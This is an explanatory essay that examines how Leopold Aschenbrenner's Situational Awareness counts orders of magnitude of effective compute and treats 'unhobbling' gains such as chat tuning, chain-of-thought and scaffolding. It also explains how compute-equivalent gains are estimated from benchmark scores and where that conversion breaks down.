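# Counting "unhobbling" gains as orders of magnitude of effective compute in Situational Awareness

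## What are effective compute and unhobbling?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI, Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is a higher bar than being a very good chatbot. He bases the date on an extrapolation from past progress. Language models improved enormously between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), while developers trained them with more computing power and better methods. If computing power and methods both improve by about as much again by the end of 2027, he reasons, another jump in ability of about the same size should follow. He calls this "counting the OOMs",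 or orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten.

Beyond that count, he expects gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities he says it already has. He describes several of these gains as multiples of computing power too, although they come from a different source.

Aschenbrenner was a recent insider when he wrote the essays. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, according to Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), and OpenAI fired him after roughly a year, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune. He then built a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, on the thesis of the essays. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, the fund grew to $45 billion and nearly collapsed in July 2026, when chip stocks fell and lenders wanted more collateral; about $10 billion survived.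 In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. He therefore has a financial stake in such forecasts, though a crash in stocks bought with borrowed money is weak evidence about AI progress in either direction.

### Training compute and the scaling curve

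A language model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as the total arithmetic this takes over the whole run. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

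Training reduces the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described the relationship between loss and compute as a power law, meaning that loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative power, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a bigger model and more data. Nearly all later studies that fit such a simple law find a power of about −0.05, according to a survey of them in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Since $10^{-0.05}$ is about 0.89, ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11% of its current value, whether the step goes from $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP or from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$. Researchers count compute in factors of ten because, under this simple law, equal factors give equal proportional improvements.

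The regularity is good enough to plan with. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that the prediction came out very close. (The fitted formula had one extra term, a floor that no amount of compute removes, so the curve flattens eventually.)

However, the forecast is about whether a model can do a researcher's job, which loss doesn't measure directly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that loss predicts performance on practical tasks, but that on some tasks performance starts to improve only once loss has dropped below a threshold. Aschenbrenner claims only that one can extrapolate abilities "roughly, qualitatively". He adds in a footnote that benchmark scores also scale steadily, and that it is usually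 a matter of finding the right log-log graph. This is a little less reassuring than he seems to intend, because a trend is a weaker guide if it appears only on well-chosen axes.

### Why multipliers become sums

The number of OOMs in a factor is its base-10 logarithm, so multiplying factors means adding their OOMs. Suppose a lab spends 100 times as much on chips, and each dollar buys chips that do ten times as much arithmetic. The lab then has 100 × 10 = 1,000 times the compute, or 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs more. Factors between powers of ten have fractional OOMs, so 3x is about 0.5 OOM and 30x is about 1.5. Growth of 0.5 OOM a year is a bit more than a tripling each year, and over four years it adds up to 2 OOMs, or 100x.

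The notation is convenient, but it makes large differences look small. The gap between 5 and 6 OOMs is the gap between 100,000x and 1,000,000x. Adding OOMs is also correct only if the factors multiply, so that an improvement worth 3x by itself is still worth 3x once the other improvements are in place. That is plainly true for dollars and chips, but one would have to check whether it holds for clever techniques.

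### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A better method can reach the same loss with less arithmetic. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. A newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI illustrates this with a graph that plots training compute on a horizontal log scale and capability on the vertical axis. Each method is a rising line. The new method's line is to the left of the old one's because it reaches every level of capability with less compute, and the horizontal distance between the lines is the efficiency gain.

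Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the training compute actually used:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}$$

Suppose last year's model took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train. This year the lab has ten times as much compute, $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a method that needs a third as much compute for the same result. To match the new model with the old method, the lab would have needed $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. This is the new model's effective compute, 30 times last year's. In OOMs, the extra hardware contributes 1 and the better method about 0.5, for a total of about 1.5. The same model would have a different effective compute if it were measured against a different baseline method.

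Ho and colleagues used data on about 230 published language models to estimate the efficiency gain. They started from a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year even when the real amounts stay fixed, then fitted the growth rates to the models' results. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of about 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore nearly tripled each year, with a range of about 1.8x to 5x.

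The picture of a line sliding left breaks down in two ways that matter for converting other kinds of progress into compute. First, the lines need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks. In the comparison that Epoch AI reproduces from it, the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.3x at $10^{15}$ FLOP to 26x at $3 \times 10^{16}$, so the size of an efficiency gain depends on the scale of training. The experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP, far below a frontier run, so how fast the advantage keeps growing is uncertain, but a multiplier measured on small models may be badly off for large ones.

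Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, for about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. By the definition above, that is a gain of thirtyfold or more. But a lab cannot use that gain to build a model better than the best existing one, because the small model needs a stronger teacher, and at the frontier there isn't one. Normally, a method that gets the same result with less compute can also get a better result with the same compute. Forecasts of new abilities depend on that better result, which distillation doesn't provide.

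### The techniques behind "unhobbling"

Everything so far concerns the base model, the model produced by the main training run, which can only continue a text. A base model given the question "What is 17 × 24?" may well continue with another exam question, because exam questions on the web tend to come in lists.

Chat tuning fixes that. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers to requests, and then on people's judgments of which of several answers is better (this last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The tuned model responds to the question as an assistant would, but it may still get the number wrong if it has to produce it at once. With chain-of-thought, the model first writes out the steps, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then gives the answer, 408. Aschenbrenner compares the older practice of answering at once to making a person answer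 a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind.

With tool use, a model passes part of the work to other software. For example, the model writes a line of code, an ordinary program runs it, and the model continues from the text that comes back. Scaffolding is the software around the model that strings such steps together into a longer job. It might prompt the model for a plan, then for several candidate solutions, then for criticism of them, keeping notes and repeating the process until something passes a test. People usually call a model with tools inside such a loop an agent. Aschenbrenner also lists longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once, such as a whole codebase instead of a few pages of it.

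Some of these techniques increase test-time compute, which is the computation a model uses when it answers rather than when it trains. Chain-of-thought increases it because every written token requires computation, and so does asking the same question a hundred times and taking the most common answer. Aschenbrenner estimated that the models of mid-2024 could coherently use only hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. He guessed that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might extend this to millions of tokens, or months of work. Reinforcement learning that rewards long, useful chains of thought is now called reasoning training.

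### Two kinds of algorithmic progress

Aschenbrenner counts these improvements separately from algorithmic efficiency, even though they are all improvements in method. Some algorithmic improvements produce a better base model, and he says these work straightforwardly as multipliers on compute. Unhobbling often takes only a fraction of the compute of the main training run, and in his view it lets the base model use what it has already learned. He reasons that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict text well, but by default applies all of it to guessing the next token of some random web page.

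Aschenbrenner expects more effective compute to make models smarter. He expects unhobbling to turn a smart chatbot into something like a remote colleague, which can take on a project and come back weeks later with the result. He adds the gains from unhobbling on top of his total for effective compute but doesn't put a number on them.

It is unclear how clean the division is. Chat tuning fits the idea of releasing a hidden ability fairly well, but reasoning training fits it less well. Aschenbrenner writes that the model would need to "learn a few extra skills" such as correcting its own errors, and learning a skill is hard to distinguish from becoming more capable. Still, other researchers make a similar distinction for practical reasons. Ho and colleagues left "post-training enhancements" such as chain-of-thought prompting and better fine-tuning out of their measurements, so their rate of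 progress includes none of what Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling. Epoch AI's post notes that developers have published too little about the compute they use for post-training to establish a reliable trend.

Early in the essay, Aschenbrenner proposes to measure all three drivers, hardware, algorithmic efficiency and unhobbling, in units of effective compute. Later he concedes that unhobbling gains are "hard to put" on one scale with the other two. To measure a better training method, a researcher can train models of several sizes with the old method and the new one, plot their loss against training compute, and read off the horizontal gap between the curves. Chain-of-thought prompting leaves the parameters and training compute unchanged, so there is no new training run to compare with the old. It changes the model's score on particular tasks, perhaps a lot on arithmetic and hardly at all on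 naming the capital of France. To express that change in FLOP, one has to ask how many times more training compute the model would have needed to score as well without the technique. Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. It will differ from task to task, and for some tasks it may not exist, because a model with no web browser cannot report this morning's news however much compute went into training it.

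## What did Situational Awareness count, and what did it leave out of the total?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) judges that models went from about the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler between GPT-2 and GPT-4. For that period, and for the one from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he estimates the growth in physical compute and in algorithmic efficiency, and calls their sum "base effective compute". The table below collects the figures he gives in the text of *From GPT-4 to AGI*. It includes a row for unhobbling, but that row has no number.

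| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| **Base effective compute** | **4.5–6 OOMs** | **3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5** |
| Unhobbling | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

### The count from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The figures for physical compute come from Epoch AI, which estimated that GPT-2 took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, GPT-3 about $3 \times 10^{23}$, and GPT-4 somewhere between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$. Aschenbrenner gives the overall growth as 3,000x to 10,000x, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (Dividing the estimates actually gives 2,000x at the low end, or 3.3 OOMs, but not much depends on this.)

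About half of that growth came in a single year, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, when OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment to filling a datacentre. Situational Awareness forecasts less growth in physical compute after GPT-4 than before it, because a lab can make that move only once and the longer-run trend for frontier systems is about 0.5 OOM a year, or 2 OOMs in four years.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to estimate because the leading labs have stopped publishing their methods. Situational Awareness gives a range of 1 to 2 OOMs. The high end assumes four years at the trend rate of 0.5 OOM a year. The low end is 1 OOM because GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, with few new methods, and because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so there may only be about two years of improvements to count.

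Situational Awareness also tries to estimate the gain from better algorithms using OpenAI's prices. GPT-4 cost customers about as much per token at its launch as GPT-3 had at its own. If effective compute grew by 4 OOMs between them, the number of parameters should have grown by 2 OOMs, according to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a widely used rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameters, so GPT-4 should have cost 100 times as much. Since the price stayed about the same, better algorithms must have cancelled out those 2 OOMs, or half of the total. Situational Awareness calls this calculation "very naive", and it is, because some tricks make a model cheaper to run but not to train, and a company can change its profit margin.

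### The count from GPT-4 to 2027

For the second period, Situational Awareness estimates physical compute from what companies might spend. It calls 2 more OOMs "very likely" by the end of 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. It calls a third plausible, which would take a cluster costing $100 billion or more. For algorithmic efficiency, it continues the trend to get 2 OOMs, and allows one more in case somebody finds another improvement as important as the Transformer, which it values at very roughly 10x.

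Situational Awareness gives a best guess of about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) for the total, the "100,000x" repeated throughout the essay. This is a bit higher than its inputs suggest. If compute and efficiency each grow by 0.5 OOMs a year, they add up to 4 OOMs in four years. The essay's separate estimates also add up to 4, with 2 OOMs from compute, which it describes as very likely, and a best guess of 2 OOMs from efficiency. Getting to 5 requires either the third OOM of compute or more than four years.

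Counting more than four years is reasonable. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about 5.3 years before the end of 2027, and the trend rates would give 5.3 OOMs over that period. Aschenbrenner counts from August 2022 in a later chapter on the cost of clusters, where the largest cluster is 2 OOMs beyond GPT-4's in about 2026 and 3 OOMs beyond it in about 2028. But he also writes of "~5 OOMs in 4 years", and four years at the trend rates would give 4 OOMs. The difference is a factor of ten, as much as he credits to chain-of-thought.

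Aschenbrenner says the error bars are large, mostly because labs are running out of internet text to train on. He sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls for this reason, though he expects the labs to find a way around it.

### Unhobbling is outside the sum

Situational Awareness includes compute and algorithmic efficiency in its totals but adds nothing for unhobbling. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, it estimates gains of 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from compute and 1 to 2 from algorithmic efficiency, which sum to its total of 4.5 to 6. For the four years after GPT-4, it projects 2 to 3 from compute and 1 to 3 from algorithmic efficiency, which sum to its total of 3 to 6.

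Situational Awareness counts physical compute and algorithmic efficiencies in its totals for effective compute, but not unhobbling. According to the caption of its main graph of effective compute, the graph covers only base models, and unhobblings are "not pictured". The final tally gives a total for each period, specifies in brackets that it consists of physical compute and algorithmic efficiencies, and then lists unhobbling separately after the word "plus". The essay's illustration of the 100,000x increase also leaves out unhobbling. According to the essay, if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this speedup corresponds to the 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of base effective compute alone.

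The later chapters use the same accounting. When Aschenbrenner discusses how fast AI systems might improve once they do AI research themselves, he gives 0.5 OOM a year for algorithmic efficiencies "alone", with large gains from unhobbling "on top". He does the same in the chapter on security, where he estimates how much a lab's secret methods would be worth to a rival. He puts a number on unhobbling only once in these chapters, when he guesses that automated researchers might discover a reinforcement learning method that yields "a couple OOMs".

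However, the two kinds of algorithmic progress aren't completely separate. To show how fast algorithms improve, Situational Awareness estimates how much cheaper it became to score about 50% on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. By its estimate, the cost fell 20x and then another 30x, for a total of 600x, or nearly 3 OOMs, in less than two years. Google's Minerva, the starting point, reached its score by answering each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the endpoint, is a finished assistant that has had post-training and, according to the essay, may use more tokens to reason through a problem. Part of the 600x therefore probably belongs under unhobbling, which includes post-training and the use of test-time compute for repeated answers or longer reasoning.

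This matters less for the total than it might seem. Aschenbrenner warns that the MATH figure measures the cost of running models, which may not track the cost of training them. The trend he extrapolates, 0.5 OOM a year, matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which excludes post-training enhancements.

### The gains he states as compute

Unhobbling has no total, but four of the gains under that heading come with a multiplier:

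| Technique | Claimed equivalent | In OOMs | Where the claim applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning | A model more than 100x larger | More than 2 | Which answers human raters prefer |
| Chain-of-thought | More than 10x effective compute | More than 1 | Maths and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding, tools and similar techniques | 5–30x effective compute | 0.7–1.5 | "Many benchmarks" |
| 4 OOMs more test-time compute | About 3 OOMs of pretraining compute | About 3 | Only if a result from a board game carries over |

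These claims differ more than the column of OOMs suggests. The figure for chat tuning, from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, compares the sizes of two models, and converting it to a ratio of training compute would take a further step. Situational Awareness writes that chain-of-thought "can provide" its gain, so the 10x applies to suitable problems and may not be an average. The 5–30x comes from an Epoch AI survey of several techniques, and Situational Awareness presents it as typical.

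The largest figure in the table is a projection. Jones (2021) trained systems to play the board game Hex and found that a smaller model could match a larger one if given more compute per move. About 1.2 OOMs of extra test-time compute made up for 1 OOM of training compute. Aschenbrenner hopes that models will go from using hundreds of tokens of reasoning to millions, which is 4 OOMs. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives 3.3 OOMs of training compute, which he rounds to 3. He compares this to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is about right if one counts gains in both compute and efficiency. But he says the result depends on "a similar relationship" holding for language models, and on somebody first teaching them to use all those tokens. In mid-2024, models tended to wander off task or get stuck.

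Situational Awareness never adds its unhobbling gains together, and doing so would be a mistake. The sum would be about 7 OOMs, more than the essay's best guess for compute and algorithms combined. Chat tuning and chain-of-thought were already in wide use when the essay was written, whereas the 4 OOMs of test-time compute were hoped for by 2027, so the sum wouldn't describe progress in either period. Long reasoning is also largely chain-of-thought taken further, so adding both would count some of the same gain twice.

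Situational Awareness also makes a few looser comparisons, without estimating how much compute each gain is equivalent to. It calls longer context "effectively a large compute efficiency gain", because a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant material can outperform a much larger one with 4,000. It also notes that simple scaffolding lets GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of coding problems.

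OpenAI kept improving GPT-4's post-training after its release, and the model gained nearly 100 points on a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Aschenbrenner points out that this is about the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, which differ in price by about 50x. He doesn't claim that the new post-training was worth 50x the compute.

### The gains he states only as scores

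For the rest of its evidence, Situational Awareness reports scores before and after each improvement. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% by itself, against 14–23% with the scaffolding of Devin, an early coding agent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 built on the same base model on a set of agent tasks. The base model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%. The improved post-training also raised GPT-4's score from about 50% to 72% on MATH, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

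These are big improvements, but the scores alone don't give a compute-equivalent gain. The improvement from 5% to 40% might be worth 3x more compute if METR's score rises steeply with training compute, but if the score hardly rises, the same improvement might be worth 1,000x or have no equivalent.

The missing numbers matter most for the step from chatbot to agent. Situational Awareness lists three things a model must do before it can work like a colleague: learn the background that a new employee picks up in the first month, think for much longer about a problem, and operate a computer as a person does. Only the longer thinking has a compute equivalent, the estimate from Hex. For the other two, the essay describes what the model would be able to do but gives no measurement.

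### Where the third half-OOM came from

Some readers have nevertheless taken the rate for unhobbling to be 0.5 OOM a year, the same as for the other two drivers. A mid-2025 online audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts lists this rate for all three and quotes him as writing "another half-OOM per year" for unhobbling. That phrase does not appear in *From GPT-4 to AGI* or any later chapter. The audit also gives the total for the three drivers as roughly one OOM a year, although three rates of 0.5 add up to 1.5.

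A careful reader could infer that unhobbling also adds about 0.5 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner opens the essay with three "trendlines" and gives two of them, compute and algorithmic efficiencies, a rate of about 0.5 OOM a year each. He also proposes measuring all three in effective compute. The PDF of the whole series has a figure that divides progress into compute, algorithmic efficiencies and unhobbling, though he labels it a rough illustration. Most importantly, despite his doubts about a common scale, he judges the gains from unhobbling to be "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as the other two.

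Situational Awareness gives only a vague size for the gains from unhobbling when it describes them as of "similar magnitude" to those from compute and algorithmic efficiency. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, it counts 3.5 to 4 OOMs of growth in physical compute and 1 to 2 OOMs in algorithmic efficiency. Unhobbling gains roughly similar to both could be anywhere from 1 to 4 OOMs over the four years, or 0.25 to 1 OOM a year, and the qualifier "at least" removes the upper limit. Situational Awareness also describes algorithmic progress, including unhobbling, as "maybe even a majority of the gains on the current trend". This doesn't narrow the range, because if compute and algorithmic efficiency contribute equally, any gain from unhobbling makes algorithmic progress the majority.

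Aschenbrenner may have believed that unhobbling adds 0.5 OOM a year, but that figure is a reader's inference. It shouldn't be cited as his estimate, and a later finding that unhobbling progressed at that rate wouldn't confirm a forecast he made.

### A quantity to add, or a change of kind?

Whether unhobbling belongs in the total depends on what kind of thing it is. If it is an amount of effective compute like the others, 0.5 OOM a year would add 2 OOMs over four years. That would raise the best guess in Situational Awareness from 5 OOMs to 7, or from 100,000x to 10,000,000x. Unhobbling would also be interchangeable with compute, so a lab whose new chips arrived late could make up the difference with better scaffolding.

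Beyond its multipliers, Situational Awareness gives other support for the view that unhobbling can stand in for scale. It says that solving the problem of long reasoning would be "equivalent to a huge OOM scaleup", and that an agent that can do a remote worker's job may not need a base model much better than GPT-4. It also says that simple unhobbling could bring AGI earlier than 2027.

Elsewhere, Situational Awareness treats unhobbling as a change in what a model can be used for. It calls the expected gains "step-changes" and says it is "completely wrong" to picture the AI of 2027 as ChatGPT with a much smarter model inside. It compares a model that is still hobbled to a bright new employee who arrived five minutes ago and isn't much use yet, because they haven't read the company's documents or met anyone. A higher IQ wouldn't fix that. One way the forecast might fail, it says, is that unhobbling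 falls short and "we are stuck with merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". On this view, more base effective compute makes the chatbot more expert but can't turn it into a coworker without unhobbling.

Treating unhobbling as a change of kind fits the forecast better. It explains why Situational Awareness leaves unhobbling out of the total and always describes it by its result, a chatbot or an agent. The essay doesn't treat unhobbling this way throughout, and it may not need to, because the techniques differ. A model either has access to a computer or doesn't, but longer reasoning seems more like extra scale, since it helps a model solve harder problems of a kind it could already attempt.

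The forecast still depends on unhobbling, even though the total leaves it out. GPT-2 was a plain base model, while the GPT-4 that Situational Awareness compares to a smart high-schooler was a chat-tuned assistant that could write out its reasoning. The jump between them therefore came from both 4.5 to 6 OOMs of base effective compute and the unhobbling that happened along the way. For about 5 more OOMs to produce another jump of the same size, the years to 2027 would also have to bring unhobbling worth about as much as the change from base model to chatbot.

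## How is a benchmark gain turned into a multiple of training compute?

Aschenbrenner's figure of 5–30x for scaffolding, tools and similar techniques comes from a 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The researchers compared post-training enhancements, their term for ways of improving a model after its main training run. Ten points on a set of maths problems may be a bigger or smaller improvement than ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, so they converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

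### The definition

Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score on a benchmark. Add the enhancement and measure the score again. Then estimate $C'$, the compute at which a plain model, meaning one without the enhancement, would reach the enhanced model's score. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose a plain model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP scores 40%, and a better prompt raises this to 50%. If a plain model would need $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to score 50%, the prompt has a CEG of 5, or about 0.7 OOM. The definition assumes that developers divide compute optimally between model size and data, since otherwise the original training compute $C$ isn't the least needed to get the original score.

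To get the two scores, a researcher only has to run the benchmark twice. $C'$ is harder to get, because it is the training compute of a model that usually doesn't exist and would cost several times as much to train as the original. The researcher has to infer $C'$ from the plain model's scaling curve, which relates its score to its training compute. A CEG therefore depends on that curve as much as on the enhancement.

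### Estimating the missing training run

The most cautious method is to find a small model that, with the enhancement, beats a larger model without it. In one of the survey's cases, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the most promising. This beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered once. OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about 26 times as much compute. The larger model did worse even with that much more compute, so the CEG is more than 26.

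This lower bound needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, except that more compute doesn't make the plain model worse. However, its size depends on which models a lab happened to train. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and all of them saw the same amount of text. A comparison within that family can only give a ratio of about 8, 9 or 67. This is why 9 and 67 keep turning up in the survey, for techniques as different as step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning on scientific papers. (If the small enhanced model falls just short of the large plain one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough point estimate instead.)

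A second method is to draw a straight line through the plain models' scores, with compute on a log scale. If multiplying compute by $R$ adds $S$ points, each point costs $\log_{10}(R)/S$ OOMs. An enhancement that adds $\Delta$ points is then worth

$$\text{CEG} = R^{\Delta/S}$$

The line gives a specific number, while the bound gives only a minimum, but the line can be far off outside the range of the data. The survey uses both methods to estimate how much fine-tuning improved Minerva, Google's maths model, on the MATH benchmark. The bound is 67x and the line gives 1,700x. Davidson and colleagues call some of their estimates from such lines implausibly high, and put the bound in their main table.

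A straight line also can't fit benchmark scores indefinitely, because no model scores more than 100%. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, levels off at both ends. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) credits Finnveden and Owen with earlier work that used both shapes to extrapolate benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) uses a sigmoid to convert the gain from reasoning training into a multiple of training compute. It fits the curve to the training compute and scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divides that by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

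For a curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the reading-off step is

$$\log_{10} C' = m + \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\right)$$

where $p^*$ is the enhanced score as a fraction, $m$ is the number of OOMs at which a plain model scores 50%, and $k$ is the steepness. The fraction in brackets is the odds of a correct answer, so on this curve every OOM of compute multiplies the odds by the same factor.

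The same gain in points can therefore correspond to very different multiples of compute. On an invented benchmark where each OOM of compute multiplies the odds by four, going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, which is equivalent to about 2x compute. Going from 89% to 99% raises them from about 8 to 99, which is equivalent to about 64x. The larger multiple may well be realistic, since the last few problems on a test are often the hardest. But near the ceiling, a one-point measurement error also changes the estimate a lot, and there are usually few plain models scoring that high to check the curve against.

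Another weakness of Epoch AI's fit probably makes the CEG too low. Later models in a family had better algorithms as well as more compute, but the fit attributes all of their improvement to compute. It therefore overstates how much compute helps, and a plain model seems to need less extra compute to catch up than it really does.

### A worked case

One of the survey's calculations, simple enough to follow in full, concerns a better way to train a verifier. Under "outcome supervision", a verifier learns from whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck counts as a good one. Under "process supervision", the verifier learns from a judgment on every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two on maths problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In their direct comparison, a large verifier judged the steps, since human judgments would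 have been expensive to collect.

Process supervision scored about 8 points higher. To convert this into compute, Davidson and colleagues needed to know what 8 points cost on this test. With outcome supervision, the small model scored 52%, and a model with roughly 200 times as much training compute scored 72%. So 200x bought 20 points, and on a straight line the 8 points are worth

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

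In OOMs, 200x is 2.3, so each point costs about 0.115 OOM and 8 points cost about 0.9.

The estimate is fairly robust to small errors in the measured gain. If the true gain were 6 points, the CEG would be about 5, and if it were 10 points, about 14. The enhanced score of about 60% also lies between the two measured scores, so the estimate requires no extrapolation. But the line is drawn through only two models, and the survey's appendix recommends at least three scales for this method.

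The CEG also depends on the choice of baseline. Lightman and colleagues had two versions of outcome supervision, one that checked the final answer automatically and one that relied on the large verifier's judgment, and wrote that it was unclear which was the fairer comparison. Davidson and colleagues measured the gain over the better-performing version, which makes the CEG smaller.

Now change one number. Suppose that 200x more compute had bought only 5 points on this test instead of 20, while process supervision still added 8. The same formula gives

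$$200^{8/5} \approx 4{,}800$$

The technique and the improvement in score are the same, but the gain is now worth 3.7 OOM instead of 0.9. Small errors in the score also change the multiple far more, since a gain of 6 points would now be worth about 580x and a gain of 10 points about 40,000x. Because 8 points is more than the larger model gained, the calculation now relies on a part of the curve that no one has observed.

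A very large CEG can therefore mean that a technique is excellent or that further training does little for that benchmark, and the number alone doesn't show which. It may also imply a training run that nobody could carry out. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough training data for a frontier run many orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025, and that filling the gap with synthetic data would probably change the scaling curve.

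### What the survey did and found

Davidson and colleagues examined fourteen post-training enhancements and grouped them into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. For each technique they took the scores from one published paper, usually the one that introduced it, and estimated the CEG at the scale that paper used, without running experiments of their own. For two of the scaffolding methods they found too little data to make an estimate.

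Most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and techniques that only change the prompt needed no fine-tuning. This suggests that, with little or no extra training, a developer can get improvements that would otherwise take a much bigger training run.

The CEG does not include the extra compute needed to run the enhanced model, which the survey lists separately. Many techniques needed none, but some multiplied the compute per answer by 100 or more, usually because the model had to write many candidate solutions. A technique with a CEG of 10 that multiplies the compute per answer by 100 may be worthwhile for a single hard problem, but not for a chatbot with millions of users.

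The exact range in the essay matches Epoch AI's web summary of the survey, published under the same title, which puts the typical CEG at 5x to 30x "for relevant benchmarks". Situational Awareness changes this to "on many benchmarks". The change matters because a relevant benchmark tests what the technique is meant to improve, so the range describes gains on those tasks, not an average over everything a model does. One model in the survey learned to use several tools and improved a lot on factual questions and arithmetic, but not significantly on translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

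More training compute, by contrast, tends to improve a model at most things at once. Davidson and colleagues say explicitly that a CEG of 5 on some benchmark doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as 5x more compute. The essay's phrase "effective compute gains" doesn't make that distinction, so a reader could easily take the 5–30x to be the same kind of gain as one from a better training algorithm.

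### Where the conversion breaks down

The invented verifier case shows what happens when the plain curve is shallow. If the curve is completely flat, no amount of compute gives the enhanced score, and the CEG is undefined. If it slopes downward, the formula still produces a number, but a meaningless one. Davidson and colleagues got such a number when they checked their chain-of-thought estimate on a second set of models. On Aqua, a set of maths questions, the plain model with 175 billion parameters did worse than the one with 52 billion. The calculation gave chain-of-thought a CEG of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though chain-of-thought raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

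*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on a single task follows no predictable scaling law. Scores may rise and fall, show no trend, or stay flat and then jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as little as 39% of tasks scale reliably. It adds that a careful choice of metric removes only some of the irregularity, which counts against Aschenbrenner's suggestion that one usually just has to find the right graph. Averages are more predictable. According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), earlier work found that compute predicts performance across a group of benchmarks even where single tasks are noisy.

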